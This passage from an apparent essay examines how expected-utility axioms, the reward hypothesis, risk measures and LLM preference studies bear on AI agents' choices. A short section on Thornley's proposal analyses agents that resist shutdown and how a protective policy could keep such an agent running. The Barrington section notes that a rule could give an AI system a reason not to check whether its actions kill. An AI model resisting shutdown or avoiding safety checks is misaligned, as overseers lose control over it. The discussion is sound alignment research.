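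An agent that ignores closed branches can still base its choices on the past. Suppose an expected-utility agent's utility is the square root of its total earnings in millions of dollars, and it must choose between $1M for sure and an even chance of $2.5M or nothing. If it has earned nothing, it takes the sure $1M (expected utility 1 against 0.79). If it has already earned $10M, it gambles (3.349 against 3.317). This agent obeys independence, but its state has to include its past earnings.

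### What the reward hypothesis assumes

The reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected sum of some reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point onwards, the histories it produces are at least as good. They also let the discount vary from step to step, so their result covers several common versions of reinforcement learning.

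They then assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, including the two-way version of independence. These axioms imply that there is a utility function over whole histories whose expected value matches the preferences. We could define the reward for a step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, but this reward might depend on everything that happened before, as in Shah's construction.

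A fifth axiom makes the reward depend only on the latest step. In its simplest form, without discounting, suppose a robot is equally likely to have a good day or a bad day, and has to sweep the hall before one of them. The axiom requires the robot not to care which, since it is equally likely to sweep either way. With discounting, a step can also shrink the difference between the futures that follow it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ such that

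u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where t is a step, h is the history that follows it, and the agent ranks distributions by the expected value of u.

If discounts above 1 are allowed, the fifth axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to a condition that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed called "Memoryless", which requires that adding the same first step to two prospects never changes which is better. The agent that gambles only after earning $10M violates Memoryless because its preference depends on what has already happened. The running agent instead violates independence, because its preference depends on what might have happened but didn't.

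An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), had shown that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest step. For example, a robot might have to turn left in either one of two rooms and right in the other, so whether a left turn is good depends on what the robot does in the other room. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth axiom, and adding memory to the state can fix it.

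They also reply to the evidence that people violate expected utility by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. That reply works for people who violate it by mistake. But if someone still endorses the Allais choices after careful thought, and cares only about the money, their goal itself violates independence, and no reward can express it.

### Objectives that aren't averages

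Suppose an engineer gives an agent the same objective as the agent in the running example, and finds its policy by working backwards through the ticket tree. The resulting policy accepts the swap and is worth 0.992 at the start, although the policy of declining is worth 1. More computing power wouldn't help, because every step of the calculation was exact.

The same thing can happen with any objective that violates the weak version of independence, because after a chance event, backward induction can pick an option that isn't part of the best plan. So a single backward pass that applies such an objective at each node won't be exact in every tree.

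Expected utility always passes this test once the state includes the total so far. An exponential utility function doesn't even need the total, because adding a fixed sum c to every outcome multiplies every utility by the same number:

−e^(−a(x + c)) = e^(−ac) · (−e^(−ax)).

The ranking of the agent's options therefore stays the same. Linear and exponential functions are the only smooth increasing utility functions with this property. An exponential function lets an engineer build in some caution without giving the agent more to remember.

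Conditional value at risk is a more drastic way to make an agent cautious. At the 20% level, it is the average result over the worst 20% of cases. For L2, those cases are a 1% chance of nothing and a 19% chance of $1M, which average $950,000. L1 always gives $1M, so an agent that maximises this measure plans to decline the swap. But if one of the 11 tickets comes up, the worst 20% of R is a 9.1% chance of nothing and a 10.9% chance of $5M, which average $2.73M, so the agent now wants to swap.

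Engineers can handle this conflict in several ways, which match the four methods of choice. Here is what each does in the tree with the $10,000 exit:

| What the engineer does | Method of choice | What the agent does | Worst-20% average at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the agent replan from scratch at every step | Naive | Goes on, then swaps | $950,000 |
| Works backwards, applying the measure afresh at each node | Sophisticated | Pays to leave | $990,000 |
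| Finds the best complete policy at the start and fixes it | Resolute | Goes on and keeps the million | $1,000,000 |
| Nests the measure, so that each stage uses the next stage's value | Recursive | Goes on, then swaps | $950,000 |

The resolute solution doesn't require comparing every policy. Choose a target b and score each final sum x, in millions, as

b − 5·max(b − x, 0),

where 5 is 1 divided by 20%. The worst-20% average of any policy is the highest expected score it gets under any target. An engineer can therefore find the best policy for each target by ordinary backward induction, then keep the target and policy with the highest score. In the ticket tree, the best target is $1M. With that target, S scores 1 and R scores 0.545, so the agent declines the swap. If it chose a new target at the node, it would choose $5M, and R would score 2.73.

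Once the target is fixed, the agent maximises an expected utility. But the right target depends on possibilities that are later ruled out. If the 89 tickets had each paid $5M, the best target would have been $5M and the agent would have swapped. So the agent does not maximise a single utility function across problems.

When money arrives in stages, the agent also needs to remember how much it has to know how far it is from the target. Bowling and colleagues give another example of a cautious agent that needs memory. It receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its objective is the average total minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. The agent can only do this if it remembers the first reward.

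Suppose the first reward is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the penalty is three times the variance. If the agent then chooses the opposite reward, its total is always 1, so it scores 1. If it always chooses 1, it scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. So the agent sometimes turns down a reward to make its total predictable. Bowling and colleagues trace the need for memory to their fifth axiom, but this objective also violates independence, because the agent prefers a total of 2 to a total of 1, yet prefers a sure 1 to an even chance of 2 or 1. Adding memory lets some reward function pick out the best policy in this environment, but it doesn't make the objective an expected utility.

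With nesting, the agent never wants to change its plan, but it no longer maximises the average of the worst 20% of final results. In the ticket tree, that average is $950,000 for going on and swapping, but the agent values this plan at $1M because the 89 tickets fill the whole of the worst 20% in the first stage.

Nesting can also make an agent far too cautious. Suppose a project pays $1M unless two independent mishaps both happen, one after the other, each with a 20% chance. The chance of getting nothing is only 4%, so the worst 20% of cases average $800,000. But an agent using the nested measure values the project at zero. After the first mishap, the worst 20% of cases are those where the second one happens, so the agent treats the first mishap as a total loss. The first mishap has a 20% chance, so it makes up the worst 20% of cases for the whole project.

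### Designs that break an axiom on purpose

A designer may want an agent to respect a limit as well as pursue a goal. Suppose a company tells its delivery agent to maximise profit while arriving at most 10 minutes late on average. A fast route earns $1 and arrives 10 minutes late. A cheap route earns $3 but arrives 20 minutes late, so the agent has to prefer the fast one. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets this choice or makes an on-time delivery that earns nothing. If the agent plans to take the cheap route, it will be 10 minutes late and earn $1.50 on average. That is within the limit and more profitable than planning to take the fast route, which would earn $0.50 on average.

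This violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example. If the agent reapplies the limit after the toss, it will take the fast route, so before the toss it would pay almost $1 to lock in the cheap one. The company can avoid this by fixing the whole policy in advance.

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes stricter limits, which forbid acts such as killing however much good they would do. A rule that ranked acts by their chance of killing someone, and used other values only to break ties, would satisfy independence and violate continuity, like Hammond's patient. But it would forbid driving to the supermarket whenever staying at home was even slightly less likely to kill someone. Barrington therefore has the agent round the expected seriousness of its violations before comparing acts. If a killing counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1, a 1% risk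 of killing has an expected seriousness of −0.01, which rounds to zero, and the agent decides by expected value.

The rounding violates independence, as Barrington shows with a man named Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If it is chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, and not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only scare her, and not pulling it will do nothing. Ronnie shouldn't pull the trigger if he knows chamber 1 is loaded, because he would certainly kill Amber. He also shouldn't pull it if he knows another chamber is loaded, because he would scare her for no reason. But if he doesn't know which chamber is loaded, the 1% risk of killing Amber rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger to avoid the risk of many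 other deaths.

Ronnie would therefore pay to avoid finding out which chamber is loaded. This looks like a money pump, since he could have kept his money by finding out and pulling the trigger anyway. Barrington's reply to money pumps is that absolutists don't judge acts only by their outcomes. Here the free alternative could require Ronnie to kill someone knowingly, which he regards as worse than taking a 1% risk. That seems a fair defence of Ronnie, but his rule would be worrying in an AI system, because it would give the system a reason not to check whether its actions will kill anyone.

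Rounding also lets an agent split a forbidden risk into small ones. Twenty independent 1% risks of a death add up to an 18% chance of at least one death. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has already taken some risk. Its choices would then depend on past risks, like those of Machina's agent.

Barrington describes two ways to train such an agent. One is to punish it for taking a forbidden risk even when nothing goes wrong, such as prescribing a painkiller that cures a headache but had a 50% chance of killing the patient. The other is to train one module to maximise reward and a second to veto its riskier proposals. Barrington argues that neither agent would learn to maximise expected value, because training never rewards it for taking forbidden risks. This answers the worry about pressure from training, but the first agent still maximises expected reward if the risks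 it takes count as part of the outcome. It violates independence only if we describe outcomes solely by who lives and who dies.

Thornley's proposal gives up completeness instead. He wants agents that don't resist being shut down, so he suggests giving them preferences only between outcomes in which they shut down at the same time. Such an agent would rather make 60 paperclips than 50 before shutting down at six o'clock, but it has no preference between making 50 before a six o'clock shutdown and making five before a noon shutdown. Adding a paperclip to either option wouldn't give it a preference. The agent would therefore leave the shutdown button alone if blocking it meant making one fewer paperclip for each possible shutdown time, even if blocking it would let the agent run for longer.

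An agent like this can still satisfy independence, and Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule would protect it from the usual money pump for preference gaps. But that protection could undermine the original aim. Suppose the agent turns down five paperclips by noon to keep its options open, then has to choose between four by noon and 50 by six. Thornley's policy forbids choosing the four, so the agent keeps running as if it preferred to run longer, though it has no such preference.

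### Testing language models

Many AI agents now run on large language models, which first learn to predict text. Developers often train these models further with reinforcement learning, but the reward in training is separate from the money or other prizes described in a prompt. So a model trained to maximise expected reward could still make the Allais choices when someone asks it to choose between lotteries.

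In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a list of 500 outcomes that included receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted utilities to the answers, so two outcomes got very different utilities when a model reliably chose one over the other. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, where the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

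They then asked about lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when models had to work out the probabilities themselves, as in questions about who will win an election. In that case, the correlation between the gap and scores on a general knowledge test was −0.68.

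This is evidence that larger models come closer to expected utility. An agent as cautious as the running agent would have stood out, since it values an even chance of $1M or nothing at 0.25, while the average utility of the two outcomes is 0.5. But a small average gap can hide an Allais pattern, which may depend on small differences near certainty. For example, the running agent values L1 only 0.008 more than L2.

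Several studies from 2026 cast doubt on how much these utilities mean. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged the best. Work done for outcomes the models ranked highly beat work done for outcomes they ranked low only 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Working for a higher-ranked outcome did not clearly improve the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging the models to do well improved it in 25.

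The models may already have been trying as hard as they would for any acceptable cause, but they did better when urged, so they had not reached the limit of their ability. A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highest.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same across tasks, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. An agent whose exchange rates changed between tasks could make a trade during one task and reverse it at a loss during the next. It could do this even if it obeyed independence within each task, because its preferences between outcomes would have changed, as the potential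 addict's do.

Models have a related problem when they judge what someone else wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels. Their judgements of single items and of pairs of priced offers didn't fit one utility function.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms directly and found that models complied more often when they reasoned before answering. In the independence test, models were instructed to maximise their monetary gain. One question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The agent in the running example would pass this test too, because the first option is at least as good whatever happens. An Allais test needs options that involve a trade-off and a model that is free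 to decide how much it dislikes risk.

The same study also tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on simple gambles. When it reasoned without being told what to maximise, it weighted probabilities almost linearly and usually took the option with the higher average payoff. A model that always took that option would prefer L2 to L1 and L4 to L3. But when the prompt told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it gave even high probabilities little weight, much as the running agent does.

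The model also strongly preferred an urn with known odds to one with unknown odds. Red was the winning colour in every bet, so a model that treated red as less likely to be drawn from the unknown urn could prefer the known one and still maximise expected utility. To find an Ellsberg pattern, the experimenters would have to test whether the model also preferred the known urn when the other colour won.

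The wording of a choice also affects what models choose. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) found that models often behaved as prospect theory predicts, taking more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that much of the variation depended on the scenario. Prospect theory gives probabilities non-linear weights, so it allows violations of independence, but choosing differently when only the wording changes is a separate fault. The agent in the running example would make the same choice however someone described the sums.

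*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that "independence of irrelevant alternatives" had the weakest scores of any axiom across all the models it tested. Despite its name, this condition differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. It concerns whether adding another option to a menu changes the choice between the original options, while their axiom concerns adding the same prize to two lotteries. The models with the worst scores also tended to choose by an option's position in the list.

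Because language models often answer the same question differently, even a good Allais test can mislead. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) discusses earlier findings that random choice can produce the common ratio effect in an expected-utility agent. Suppose an agent picks the safer option 80% of the time when the chances of winning are high. When both chances are much smaller, the options are closer in value, so it picks the safer one only 55% of the time. It then switches from safe to risky in 36% of pairs and from risky to safe in only 11%, even though it picks the safer option more often than not in both cases. Experimenters can check for this by also asking the model what sure sum each lottery is worth.

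### Putting a model through the tree

None of these experiments compares a model's plan with what it does after a chance event. Mazeika and colleagues came close with 20 two-step problems, where each starting state had given probabilities of leading to a good or bad ending. Larger models gave the starting states values that were more consistent with the endings they led to, much as the Bellman equation requires. But the models only ranked the states and never had to act in one and then choose again.

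*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models a series of contracts to accept or refuse as their wealth changed. The study looked for the estimated chance of success above which each model accepted, then fitted a utility function to the results. The running agent would also have such a threshold. If every contract had a prize and penalty of the same fixed size, some increasing utility function would fit its thresholds, even though the agent violates independence.

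To find out which premise a model gives up, experimenters would first need one that reliably prefers L1 to L2 and R to S. They could then put it through the ticket tree in different ways. These are the answers to expect from a model with the running agent's preferences, with an expected-utility agent for comparison:

| Method | L1 or L2 in one draw | Binding choice before the draw | Free choice after the draw | Pays $10,000 to leave |
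|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | L1 | Keep the million | Swap | No |
| Sophisticated | L1 | Keep the million | Swap | Yes |
| Resolute | L1 | Keep the million | Keep the million | No |
| Recursive | L1 | Swap | Swap | No |
| Expected utility | L2 | Swap | Swap | No |

Experimenters can also test separability in a language model by letting it reach the choice node, deleting the earlier part of the conversation and asking again, which is impossible with people. If the model keeps the million only when the conversation includes the 89 tickets that didn't come up, those tickets are affecting its choice. Experimenters would need to repeat each question many times and use unfamiliar sums, since a model trained on text about Allais's problem may reproduce a textbook answer. The stakes should also matter to the agent's task, such as a budget it needs to finish its work, because Zhou and Ackerman's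 results suggest that a prize may not affect what a model does even if the model states a preference for it.
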